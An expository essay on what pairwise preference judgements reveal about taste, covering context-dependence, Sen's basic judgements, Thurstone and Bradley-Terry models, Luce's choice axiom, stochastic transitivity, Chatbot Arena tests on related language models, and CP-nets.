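# Learning taste from pairwise choices: what "A preferred to B in this context" can and cannot tell us

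## Taste, preference and comparison in a context

A pairwise comparison is a person's judgment that they prefer one of two options or that the two tie. Learning taste from pairwise comparisons means collecting many of these judgments and building a model that predicts which of two new options the same person would prefer. Philosophers and economists study what preferences are and how they are structured, psychologists study how people make these judgments, and AI developers collect many comparisons to train language models.

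Comparisons are attractive as data because they are easy for people to make. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on how developers train language models, Lambert points out that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. But a comparison records only which option the person preferred, without their reasons or the circumstances in which they were judging.

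Take an editor with two candidate opening sentences. The plain one, A, is "The cellar stairs are steep and unlit." The ornate one, B, is "Behind the cellar door the stairs fall away, steep and unlit, into a darkness older than the house." For a safety leaflet the editor prefers A. For a ghost story the editor prefers B. Written as records, the two verdicts look like this:

| Person | Context | Option A | Option B | Answer |
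|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Opening of a safety leaflet | Plain sentence | Ornate sentence | A |
| Editor | Opening of a ghost story | Plain sentence | Ornate sentence | B |

Context here means anything that may change the answer, other than the features of the two sentences. Strictly, that includes the person choosing, who has a separate column only because a taste always belongs to someone.

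The answer column can also hold "tie", which an editor may tick either because they are undecided or because they don't care which option they get. The record looks the same in both cases. Hilary Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, describes a woman, Theresa, who is torn between an ascetic religious life and a sensual one. She ranks neither above the other, but she is undecided rather than indifferent, and she would object if someone settled the matter by tossing a coin.

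### Choice, liking, preference, betterness

Even a clear answer of "A" is open to four readings.

"A preferred to B in this context" may record a choice, meaning what the person did. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). One reason to hesitate is that the editor could send A to the printer because the publisher forbids long sentences in leaflets, while thinking B the better opening even for a leaflet. Also, in many datasets, people click a button to choose an answer to a question and never receive the option they pick.

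A record of a choice also doesn't show how much the person enjoys each option. The editor may like both sentences, or neither. A person can even choose the option they enjoy less. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen allowed for this in his 1967 essay *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, which Putnam discusses at length. On Sen's account, calling one thing "nicer" than another commits the speaker to choosing it only if no other value judgement gives a reason for choosing the alternative. Sen called such judgements non-compulsive. The editor can find B nicer and still print A because A better serves the leaflet's purpose.

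The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They concern value rather than plain fact, belong to an agent, and relate one item to another, unlike "good" or "desired", which apply to single items. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, holds that preferences in economics are total evaluations, meaning judgements that one thing is better than another, all things considered. Erik Angner rejects that account in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) and argues that economics needs no such explicit definition. Whoever is right about economics, the distinction between total and partial evaluations matters when collecting comparisons. An editor asked which of two sentences is clearer may choose A while preferring B overall. If the dataset records the answer but not the question, its users can't tell whether the editor judged A clearer or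 better overall.

Finally, someone might read the record as a judgement that A is better, and not just better by the editor's standards. The editor could be wrong about that. Formal notation does not distinguish betterness from preference, since logicians use the same symbols for both, and the two seem to have the same structural properties. Whether a preference is evidence of betterness is a separate question that needs its own arguments.

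A model of taste needs to represent what a person prefers, but we observe only the answer they give, so we have to infer the preference.

### From a preference to a taste

The word "taste" is fashionable but loosely defined. Nguyen (2026), in *Why We Like Things*, collects examples from the technology industry, including OpenAI's president calling taste "a new core skill", and observes that people who invoke taste often fail to explain what it is. They tend to treat it as something some people have more of than others. Nguyen contrasts this with nineteenth-century Britain, where a parliamentary committee looked into how to improve the nation's taste and the government then founded design schools. Both usages are about *good* taste. A model learned from comparisons doesn't need that idea, because it is meant to capture what this editor prefers, whether those preferences are refined or coarse.

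A taste is a pattern of preferences that is reasonably stable and extends to options the person has not yet seen. A single choice of A over B for a leaflet fits many patterns: the editor may favour short sentences, or may dislike figures of speech. To find out which, we would have to ask the editor to choose between a short metaphor and a long literal sentence. If the editor's answers to the same pair change from month to month for no identifiable reason, there is not much of a taste to learn. Lambert warns that preferences drift, both while people are labelling data and afterwards.

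In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested how well a user's preferences can be inferred from a few verdicts. They wrote five user profiles with the help of GPT-4 and had GPT-4 Turbo answer comparisons as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then inferred each profile from some of that user's verdicts, and a second model used the inferred profile to predict the user's verdicts on new prompts. With no profile, the predictions matched 53% of the verdicts on average. A profile inferred from two verdicts raised this to 64%, and one inferred from 32 verdicts raised it to 76%. The true profile gave 80%, so 32 verdicts provided most of the improvement that the true profile did. The users were simulated, however, and a model answering from a short written profile probably has more consistent preferences than a person does.

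### Kinds of context

The editor's preference reversed because the purpose changed. Purpose is perhaps the most familiar kind of context, and it also matters outside writing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A purpose often implies a criterion, but a question can also state one directly, for example by asking which option is clearer or more frightening.

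A second source of variation is the person and their situation. Pitis and colleagues point out that doctors and laypeople may prefer different answers to the same medical question, and that the best advice on etiquette may vary with where the user lives. In both examples, it is the reader's situation that matters, and the reader may not be the person giving the verdict. Our editor judges on behalf of tenants. If the tenants were different, for example if many of them were still learning English, the verdict could change, just as it could with a different editor.

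A choice can also depend on the menu, the set of options on offer. Suppose the editor also has a sentence C, twice as long as B and full of overwrought imagery. Next to C, the ornate sentence may look restrained, and the editor may like it more, although neither A nor B has changed.

The answer scale can also affect which preference people report. Lambert describes two scales used to compare AI outputs. One has five points, with a tie at the midpoint. The other has eight points and no midpoint, so everyone must favor one output. An editor with hardly any preference between two sentences would report a tie on the five-point scale and a slight preference on the eight-point scale.

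### Notation

Logicians write A ≻ B for "A is preferred to B" and A ∼ B for indifference. As they usually understand ≻, A ≻ B rules out B ≻ A. Without their contexts, the editor's two verdicts become A ≻ B and B ≻ A, which contradict each other even though the editor isn't confused. Restoring the context removes the contradiction, because A is preferred for the leaflet and B for the ghost story. One could instead include the purpose in the options and compare "the leaflet opens with A" with "the leaflet opens with B". Most philosophers lean this way, since they take the objects of preference to be propositions and not things.

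People do not always give the same answer twice, so models of comparison usually work with probabilities. Three expressions are enough:

- **P(A over B)** is the probability that the person prefers A when comparing A with B, with no mention of context. If the form does not allow ties, P(A over B) and P(B over A) add up to 1. If it does, the probability of a tie makes up the difference.
- **P(A over B given c)** is the same probability in context c, for instance when c is "opening of a safety leaflet".
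- **P(A from S)** is the probability that the person picks A from the menu S. If S contains just A and B, the person has to pick one, and the question is otherwise the same, this equals P(A over B). With C added to the menu, the probabilities of picking A, B and C add up to 1.

The unconditioned probability can differ greatly from the conditioned ones. Suppose the editor compares A with B a hundred times for leaflets and picks A 95 times, then compares them a hundred times for ghost stories and picks A 10 times. P(A over B given leaflet) is then 0.95 and P(A over B given ghost story) is 0.10. Pooling all two hundred verdicts gives a P(A over B) of 105/200, or 0.525. From that figure alone, the editor would seem almost indifferent between the sentences, despite strongly preferring A for leaflets and B for ghost stories.

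### Basic and non-basic judgements

If a change of purpose can reverse a verdict, would a full enough description of the context settle it permanently? A distinction from Sen's 1967 essay helps here. As Putnam quotes it, a value judgement is "basic" to a person if no conceivable revision of factual assumptions would make that person revise the judgement, and non-basic otherwise. For example, someone may hold that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. If they would no longer hold this if the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer, the judgement is non-basic. If a person would not regard killing a human being as justifiable in any factual situation, their judgement against killing is basic.

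Sen argued that people who disagree about ends can still discuss the facts on which a non-basic judgement depends. He was opposing the view, put forcefully by the economist Lionel Robbins, that such people have nothing left to discuss. It is also hard to know whether a judgement is basic. Asking the person does not settle it, because nobody has considered every conceivable circumstance. Hypothetical cases can show that a judgement is non-basic, but a judgement that survives ten of them may fail on the eleventh. Sen concluded that "some value judgments are demonstrably non-basic, but no value judgment is demonstrably basic." Bagchi (1999), in *Recognition of complexity leads to humane solutions*, an account of Sen's work, adds that supposedly basic values very often rest, unsuspected, on factual beliefs that are false or at least doubtful.

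By this test, the editor's bare verdict, "A over B", is non-basic, because it reverses for a ghost story. "A over B for a safety leaflet" is harder to reverse but still non-basic, since the editor would presumably give it up on learning that tenants throw plain notices away unread and remember the strange ones. The editor might also give up "B over A for a ghost story" on learning that the narrator is six years old. A better candidate for a basic judgement is the principle behind the leaflet verdict, something like "for a safety leaflet, use whichever opening prevents more falls." But many editors would balk if the most effective opening turned out to be a lie about a dead child, so even this principle has an unstated condition. Adding context to a record reduces the number of ways the verdict can reverse, but we can never show that none are left.

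Not every reversal makes a judgement non-basic, though. In a later wording, which Pitis and colleagues quote, Sen calls a judgement basic if it "is supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances". This concerns the scope of the judgement, not the influences on the person who makes it. If tiredness alone makes the editor prefer A in the morning and B late at night, context in the broad sense has changed the verdict, but the editor never meant the preference for A to hold only in the mornings.

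### Comparisons as training data for AI

Much of the recent evidence on comparisons comes from training language models. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. The usual formula, Bradley-Terry, converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

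According to Lambert, that one number compresses many things, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface they used. In the lecture, Lambert also presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different AI system, and asks which is better without specifying for what or for whom. The comparison is like the editor's pair, but with no context given.

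Pitis and colleagues argue that many, perhaps most, of the comparisons in such datasets require a non-basic judgement. They connect this with the poor agreement between annotators, who typically give the same answer to a two-way comparison only about 65% of the time, when chance alone would produce 50%. They also built a dataset of more than 20,000 comparisons in which every verdict reverses in some other reasonable context. In one item, the task is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer argues from nutrition and history, and the other from economics. The first is preferable for a student's nutrition class, and the second for a business competition. When people judged a sample of these comparisons with the context stated, their verdicts matched the intended ones at least 95% of the time.

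Context may not account for the whole gap between 65% and 95%, and should not be given credit for all of it. GPT-4 Turbo generated the items under instructions that favoured clear-cut cases, which the researchers acknowledge made them rather easy. The percentages also measure different things, since the 65% is agreement between annotators and the 95% is agreement with an intended answer. Some of the disagreement in ordinary datasets may come from carelessness, and some may come from differences in taste between people who understood the context in the same way.

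## Models that give each option a single score

The Bradley-Terry formula, which developers use to train reward models, belongs to a family of models that goes back to 1927. Each model in the family gives every option a single score and predicts the verdict on a pair from the difference between their scores. These models are context-free because they use the same scores for every comparison, whatever its purpose and whatever other options are available. A reward model is a partial exception because it scores an answer to a particular prompt, as the formula in Lambert's lecture shows. Its score can therefore depend on a piece of context, such as a leaflet, only if the prompt mentions it.

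Single scores are useful because they let us use verdicts on a few pairs to predict verdicts on all the others. This works only if verdicts on different pairs are consistent with one another in a particular way, and there is now good evidence about where they aren't.

### Thurstone's noisy scale

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used inconsistencies in people's judgments to place the things they judged on a scale. Thurstone supposed that when an observer looks at a specimen, such as a sample of handwriting, an internal reaction places it on a scale of excellence. The reaction varies from one occasion to the next. Its most common position is the specimen's scale value, and its spread is what Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion. The observer judges A better than B whenever A's reaction lands above B's. The closer the two scale values are, the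 more often the reactions change order and the judgments split, so the proportion of judgments for A indicates how far apart the two specimens lie.

With normally distributed reactions, the law is:

S(A) − S(B) = x · √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2r·σ(A)·σ(B))

S is a scale value, σ is a dispersion, and x is the observed proportion converted into standard deviations, so 50% for A gives x = 0 and 84% gives x = 1. The correlation between the two fluctuations is r. For example, an observer in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both specimens.

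If r can differ for every pair, there are always more unknowns than observations. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with increasingly strong simplifications. The simplest, Case V, gives every specimen the same dispersion and sets r to zero. With the dispersion as the unit of measurement, this leaves S(A) − S(B) = √2 · x. Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling".

Thurstone also set conditions that matter for taste. The experimenter must first specify which attribute the observer is to judge. The law describes one observer who judges each pair many times, but Thurstone was willing to extend it to a group whose members each judge a pair once, provided the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens. A group of editors would be split this way if half were thinking of leaflets and half of ghost stories.

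### Bradley-Terry and the product rule

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same one in 1929. It gives:

P(A over B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of A over B equals s(A) − s(B). Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, treats this and Thurstone's simplest case as variants of one model, in which the probability of preferring A is some increasing function of the score difference. The difference between the two reactions follows a normal distribution in Thurstone's variant and a logistic distribution in Bradley and Terry's. The logistic distribution has a similar bell shape but heavier tails.

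In the logistic version, the odds of A over B are v(A)/v(B), where v(A) = e^s(A). These odds follow the product rule, which means they multiply along a chain: v(A)/v(B) × v(B)/v(C) = v(A)/v(C).

Suppose the editor is choosing an opening for a guidebook to an old house, where the preference for the plain sentence is milder than in a safety leaflet. The editor prefers the plain sentence A to the ornate B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to the overwrought C at 3 to 1. The product rule multiplies these to give odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, a probability of about 86%, even if the editor has never compared the two. Setting v to 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C reproduces all three odds.

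Thurstone's Case V adds distances between options, measured in standard deviations, where Bradley-Terry multiplies odds. If A is preferred to B at odds of 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, the distances are 0.43 and 0.67, and their sum gives an 86.5% chance that A is preferred to C. Bradley-Terry gives 85.7%. Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, notes that a table published in 1959 had already shown how close the two models' predictions for pairs are. The choice between normal and logistic noise therefore makes little practical difference for pairs.

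### Fitting the scores

Statisticians usually fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Any set of scores gives each verdict a probability, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood. A computer adjusts the scores until the likelihood stops rising.

If the editor prefers A to B in 20 of 30 comparisons and B to C in 30 of 40, scores with odds of 2 to 1 and 3 to 1 match both proportions exactly. The product rule then implies that the editor will prefer A to C 86% of the time. If the editor prefers A in only 15 of 20 direct comparisons with C, or 75%, no set of scores can match all three proportions. The maximum-likelihood scores give 63% for A over B, 72% for B over C and 81% for A over C. They predict the right total number of wins for each sentence (35 for A, 40 for B and 15 for C), but the predicted proportion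 for every pair is slightly wrong.

Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. Researchers therefore usually set one option's score to zero or make all the scores sum to zero. In Cattelan's example, 303 students in Vienna compared six universities, two at a time, as places to spend a semester abroad. With Stockholm set to zero, Thurstone's model gives Paris a score of 0.561 and London 0.982. The difference of 0.421 implies a 66% chance that a student prefers London to Paris. Stockholm was the least popular of the six, but its score of zero does not show that students disliked it.

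Because score differences add up, it isn't necessary to compare every pair. A hundred sentences form 4,950 pairs, but 99 pairs are enough to link them all in a chain. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) works out when such links are enough. The data determine how two options' scores relate if and only if a chain of comparisons connects them. An editor who has compared leaflet openings only with each other, and novel openings only with each other, has two separate scales, and more comparisons within each group won't produce a ranking across them.

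In practice, 99 pairs would be a bad plan because the editor would have to judge each pair several times and errors would accumulate along the chain. A sentence that won every comparison would also get an infinite score, since raising its score always makes its wins more probable. Cattelan mentions a modified likelihood that keeps scores finite by penalising extreme ones.

Sparse data can also leave the model untestable, however many verdicts we collect on the same pairs. If the editor compares only A with B and B with C, some set of scores will fit any proportions we observe, unless one option in a pair wins every time. We can detect a failure of the product rule only by adding a comparison that closes the loop, here A with C. Sparse comparisons are enough to produce a full ranking if the rule holds, but not to check that it does. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm discuss this trade-off for people designing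 experiments, who may need to add menus just to make the model testable.

### Luce's axiom and larger menus

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that covers menus of any size. Take a menu T and a smaller menu S inside it. For every option A in S, Luce's choice axiom states:

P(A from T) = P(A from S) × P(any member of S from T)

The person chooses as if they first decided whether to take something from S, and then chose within S as they would if S were the whole menu. Luce proved that, as long as no option has zero probability, the axiom holds if and only if each option can be given a positive number v such that the chance of picking it is its v divided by the sum of the v's on the menu. With our values of 6, 3 and 1, the editor picks A from the full menu 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. These probabilities satisfy the axiom, because the editor picks A or B from the full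 menu 90% of the time and picks A two-thirds of the time when offered only A and B, and two-thirds of 90% is 60%.

The odds of choosing A over B are 2 to 1 whether or not C is available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options do not change when other options are added or removed.

The product rule follows from it. Within a single menu of A, B and C, the odds always multiply, because P(A)/P(B) × P(B)/P(C) = P(A)/P(C). If the odds between two options stay the same when the third is removed, they must also multiply across separate pairs. But odds that multiply across pairs need not stay the same when a third option is added. Our editor could follow the product rule across pairs and still pick B more often than A once C is on the menu and makes B look restrained by comparison. We could not detect this from verdicts on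 pairs, because a pair has no third option.

Luce's axiom is stated without reference to internal reactions, but it can be derived from a noisy model of them. In this model, each option has a fixed score plus its own independent random noise, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the noise follows the double exponential (or Gumbel) distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, the choices obey Luce's axiom on every menu. Other distributions also work for pairs alone, but Yellott proved that only the double exponential works once menus of three are included.

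Yellott also found a weaker condition that singles out the same distribution. Suppose someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then chooses again from a tray with ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the total chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent noise, only the double exponential guarantees this.

The same scores can also predict whole rankings. In the Plackett-Luce model, a person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. Our editor would rank the sentences A, B, C with probability 6/10 × 3/4, or 45%. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) uses this model as a starting point for more general ones. It also defines a weaker kind of context independence, which holds if ranking a short list directly gives the same probabilities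 as ranking everything and then crossing out what is not on the short list. Thurstone's model with independent normal noise meets this condition, because crossing out one option doesn't alter the noisy scores of the others, but it violates Luce's axiom.

### Three kinds of stochastic transitivity

Whatever the noise, single scores restrict how preferences can line up. In ordinary transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Probabilities allow several versions of this, which He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, define and compare. Suppose P(A over B) is 0.6 and P(B over C) is 0.8:

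| Condition | What it implies for P(A over C) |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | Above 0.6, the smaller of the two |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Above 0.8, the larger of the two |
| Product rule | 6/7, or about 0.86 |

Every single-score model implies the strong form of transitivity. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, the gap between A and C is larger than the gap between A and B or between B and C, so the preference for A over C must be the strongest of the three. A cycle, in which the person usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, would violate even the weak form.

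People often violate the strong form, as in an example from the statistician L. J. Savage that He and Natenzon retell. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. The child would always take the second bicycle over the first, but still cannot decide between the second bicycle and the pony. Strong transitivity implies that the child should always take the second bicycle over the pony.

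Experiments with real choices follow the same pattern. In one that He and Natenzon describe, 21 students at Caltech chose between lotteries for money. For each student, the experimenters first adjusted a safe lottery and a risky one until the student was about equally likely to choose either. They then offered a third lottery that was better than the safe one in every respect. The students chose it over the safe lottery 95% of the time, but over the risky lottery only 78% of the time.

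The pattern doesn't depend on taste either. Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates picked it correctly 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. The difference arises because similar shapes are easier to compare, and conflicting values can't explain it because area is a single quantity with a right answer.

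All these results satisfy moderate transitivity, and a modified single-score model that Halff proposed in psychology in 1976 can accommodate them. The model divides the difference between two options' scores by a distance that measures how unlike the options are. For a given difference in scores, the more unlike the options are, the closer the prediction is to 50%. A proof by He and Natenzon shows that such a model can fit a set of choice probabilities if and only if they are moderately transitive. Thurstone's full law already had a similar term, the square root that contains r, but Case V leaves out its information about correlation. In the full law, when two options' fluctuations are highly correlated, the square root is small and the predicted probability is further from 50%.

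### Debreu's two recordings

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu raised an objection to Luce's axiom that also involves similar options. Suppose a listener chooses a recording of Debussy's quartet over a recording of Beethoven's eighth symphony 60% of the time. A shop then adds a second recording of the symphony, under a different conductor, which the listener likes exactly as much as the first. The v's are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 2, so by Luce's formula the chance of choosing Debussy falls from 60% to 3/7, or about 43%, and the listener would now usually choose Beethoven only because the shop stocks two recordings of it. More plausibly, Debussy keeps roughly 60% and the two Beethoven recordings share the rest. Later authors retold the example with a red bus and a blue bus.

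A listener in the mood for one Beethoven recording is in the mood for the other, but the formula goes wrong because independent noise gives each recording its own chance of coming out on top. The problem doesn't arise in Yellott's tray of drinks example because every option is duplicated equally.

The example as described does not violate the product rule, because the odds in the three pairs (3 to 2, 1 to 1 and 3 to 2) multiply correctly. The pairs would violate it if the second Beethoven recording were slightly better than the first. A listener comparing the two recordings would attend to the few details that differ and nearly always pick the better one, but would be hardly more willing to give up Debussy for it. We should therefore expect verdicts between near-copies to be more one-sided than their scores imply.

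### The Chatbot Arena test

Language models come in families of near-copies, which makes them a good test of this prediction. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one or call a tie. The site fits one Bradley-Terry score to each model and ranks the models by score. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the product rule on 1.8 million of these votes, cast between April 2023 and August 2024 and covering 129 models.

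Before looking at any votes, they sorted pairs of models by how closely the two are related. They then added one multiplier, k, for each kind of relation:

log-odds of A over B = k · (s(A) − s(B))

For unrelated models k is 1, which is plain Bradley-Terry. A k above 1 means that votes between related models are more decisive than their scores imply. The estimated k was 1.37 (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76) for two versions of the same model, 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) for two sizes within one generation, and 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) for models from the same lab but different generations. The multiplier is larger for more closely related models, as the theory predicts. If the correlation between unrelated models is zero, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a Thurstone's r of 0.47.

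A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57%, and a predicted 70% into 76%. The effect in a single pair can be larger than average. For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, while their results against the same other models imply 60.3%. In log-odds, the direct result is about 1.45 times as lopsided as the indirect estimate.

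There are less interesting explanations to rule out. Relatives tie more often, for example, so dropping ties might distort the result. Arena also shows new models to voters heavily just after launch, often against their predecessors. Bakshi and colleagues re-estimated the multipliers under a range of alternatives:

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
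| Ties modelled as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties counted as half a win | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Prompts in English only | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Separate scores for every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| First four weeks of each model dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Newer votes, April to July 2025 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

Every multiplier stays above 1. Launch timing is an unlikely explanation, because unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The estimate for versions is the least certain, because it depends on how ties are treated and comes from only 17 pairs. There are also too few newer votes to establish each multiplier separately, although jointly the multipliers do differ from plain Bradley-Terry.

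Bakshi and colleagues also measured how similar the models' answers were. Similarity of wording and formatting predicted decisive votes better than similarity of meaning did. This is consistent with voters judging near-identical answers by the few details that differ, but they note that it is only an association.

### How much the error matters

Correcting for relatives hardly changes the leaderboard. It moved models by an average of 2.2 points on the Elo scale, a rating scale from chess, and no model by more than 8. No two siblings swapped places. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and the product rule does well for those pairs. Their direct log-odds rose by 0.99 for every 1.0 implied by the models' results against shared opponents.

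More elaborate models do not help much either. Bakshi and colleagues tried several, including one that can represent cycles because it gives each language model a set of coordinates instead of a single score. On votes not used for fitting, none of these alternatives reduced the overall prediction error by more than about 0.02%, and on pairs of language models absent from the fitting data, they did worse than plain Bradley-Terry. The researchers' correction, with six extra parameters, reduced the error by about 0.1%, mostly because it predicted ties better. When they fitted a correction to older votes and applied it unchanged to newer language models, they could not establish that it improved the predicted odds.

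I think this is a strong defence of single scores for ranking a large and varied set of options, but a weaker one for choosing between two similar options. A lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one needs the very odds that single scores get wrong, and errors in those odds barely affect the average error over all votes. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes between the two versions gave the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates from plain Bradley-Terry scores, using votes against other opponents, stayed about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes there were. The practical remedy, for the lab or for an editor choosing between two drafts of the same sentence, is to compare the two directly.

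It is unclear whether reward models make the same error. They are often trained on pairs of answers from the same language model, which are about as close to near-copies as answers get. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in a large set of human judgments of summaries and found a multiplier of 1.17 when both summaries came from the same model. The multiplier was 1.02 in the training portion alone, and they consider the result inconclusive.

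### Adding a near-copy to the menu

Each Arena vote involves only two answers, so the votes can test the product rule but not the independence of irrelevant alternatives. To test the latter, Bakshi and colleagues used language models as judges. Eight models answered 200 prompts, and four other models picked the best answer from sets of two or three, giving 138,400 judgements.

The test compares two menus of three answers. Both include an answer from the same model and an answer from an unrelated outsider. The third answer comes from a sibling of the first model on one menu, and from an unrelated model about as strong as the sibling on the other. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of the outsider over the first model are the same on both menus. If Debreu was right, the sibling takes votes mainly from the first model, so those odds are higher on the menu with the sibling.

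With choices pooled over all the prompts, the log-odds rose by 0.10 on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), which multiplies the odds by about 1.1. When the researchers compared menus within each prompt, the rise shrank to 0.03 (interval −0.03 to 0.09), though two of the four judges still showed a clear effect.

Pooling can produce such a shift even if every choice obeys Luce's axiom. Suppose two siblings are both strong on coding prompts, with v = 4 against the outsider's 1, and both weak on poetry prompts, with v = 1 against the outsider's 4. The unrelated model has v = 2 on both. With the unrelated model on the menu and equal numbers of coding and poetry prompts, the outsider and the first sibling each win about 36% of the time. If the second sibling replaces the unrelated model, the outsider wins 39% and the first sibling 31%. The odds between them are unchanged on each kind of prompt.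 The pooled odds change because the siblings split the coding votes, and the tally does not separate votes by kind of prompt.

Bakshi and colleagues found that siblings tend to win and lose on the same prompts, so this probably accounts for part of the pooled effect. The votes on Arena may contain a similar mixture of voters as well as prompts. Sorting the prompts into 20 topics and scoring each model separately on each topic did not remove the multipliers, but a topic only coarsely describes what someone wanted from an answer.

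## Scores that depend on purpose, person or situation

Topics are a coarse kind of context, but a model can use finer ones. A context-dependent model replaces the single score s(A) with a conditioned score u(c, A), the score of option A in context c. Within each context, the Bradley-Terry formula stays the same:

P(A over B given c) = e^u(c,A) / (e^u(c,A) + e^u(c,B))

Our editor picks the plain sentence A over the ornate B 95% of the time for leaflets and 10% of the time for ghost stories. If we set B's score to zero in both contexts, A's score is 2.94 for leaflets and −2.20 for ghost stories. The editor's preference reverses between contexts, but the product rule holds within each one, so we can still predict the editor's choice between two leaflet openings that they have never compared.

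Only differences between scores within the same context are meaningful. Nobody asks the editor to choose between A in a leaflet and A in a ghost story, so we could add 10 to every leaflet score without changing any prediction. A higher score for A in the leaflet therefore doesn't show that the editor likes it better there.

Scores that depend on context need more data. A hundred sentences have 99 free scores in a context-free model, but 1,980 if each of twenty purposes gets its own set, and verdicts on leaflets then no longer help predict verdicts on posters. Practical models therefore share information between contexts. One way is to score each sentence on a few features, such as clarity and menace, and let the context change only how much each feature counts. Reward models do something similar, though less transparently. When the prompt describes the context, similar descriptions tend to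 produce similar scores.

### Other things being equal

Logicians studied conditional preferences without using numbers long before reward models existed. Some preferences hold *ceteris paribus*, or other things being equal. For example, when the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson told his wife that a round table is better than a square one, he meant better than a square table of much the same height, wood and price.

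Georg Henrik von Wright built this idea into *The Logic of Preference* (1963) with a principle that logicians now call amplification. Someone prefers p to q only if they prefer "p and r" to "q and r", and also "p and not r" to "q and not r", for any r that is not part of p or q. Van Benthem, Roy and Girard (2007) give an example in *Everything else being equal*. Someone may prefer losing an umbrella to losing a raincoat, but the preference could change if they also lost their boots in only one of the two cases. A fair comparison has them keep their boots in both cases or lose them in both.

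The editor's unconditional preference for the plain sentence fails this test. If r is "the text is a ghost story", the editor prefers plain to ornate when r is false and ornate to plain when r is true. We can still say that the editor prefers plain to ornate for a leaflet, other things being equal.

"Other things being equal" can also mean "other things being normal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives the example of a man who generally prefers red wine to white, but not if the red is poisoned. Van Benthem and his co-authors separate the two readings. On the equality reading, we compare only situations that agree on everything we hold fixed. Conditioned scores work the same way, which is why we could add 10 to every leaflet score. On the normality reading, the preference has unlisted exceptions. Most recorded contexts mix the two. With "opening of a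 safety leaflet", we hold the purpose fixed and assume that everything else, including the tenants' reading habits, is normal.

### CP-nets

Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, combine many conditional preferences into a structure that a computer can reason with. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, designed them for people who lack the patience, or sometimes the ability, to give numerical scores. Each feature of an outcome is a node in a diagram, and arrows run to it from its parents, the other features that the person says affect their preference about it. Each feature also has a table that ranks its values for each combination of parent values, other things being equal.

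Suppose our editor chooses a heading as well as an opening. A striking heading enlivens a plain opening, but it competes with an ornate one. The network has arrows from purpose to opening and from opening to heading, with these tables:

| Feature | Given | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | – | No ranking |
| Opening | Leaflet | Plain ≻ ornate |
| Opening | Ghost story | Ornate ≻ plain |
| Heading | Plain opening | Striking ≻ sober |
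| Heading | Ornate opening | Sober ≻ striking |

We find the best outcome by starting at the top and giving each feature its preferred value, given its parents' values. This produces a plain opening and a striking heading for a leaflet, and an ornate opening and a sober heading for a ghost story. Boutilier and colleagues prove that at least one consistent ranking exists if the arrows never form a loop. If they do form a loop, the tables may contradict each other.

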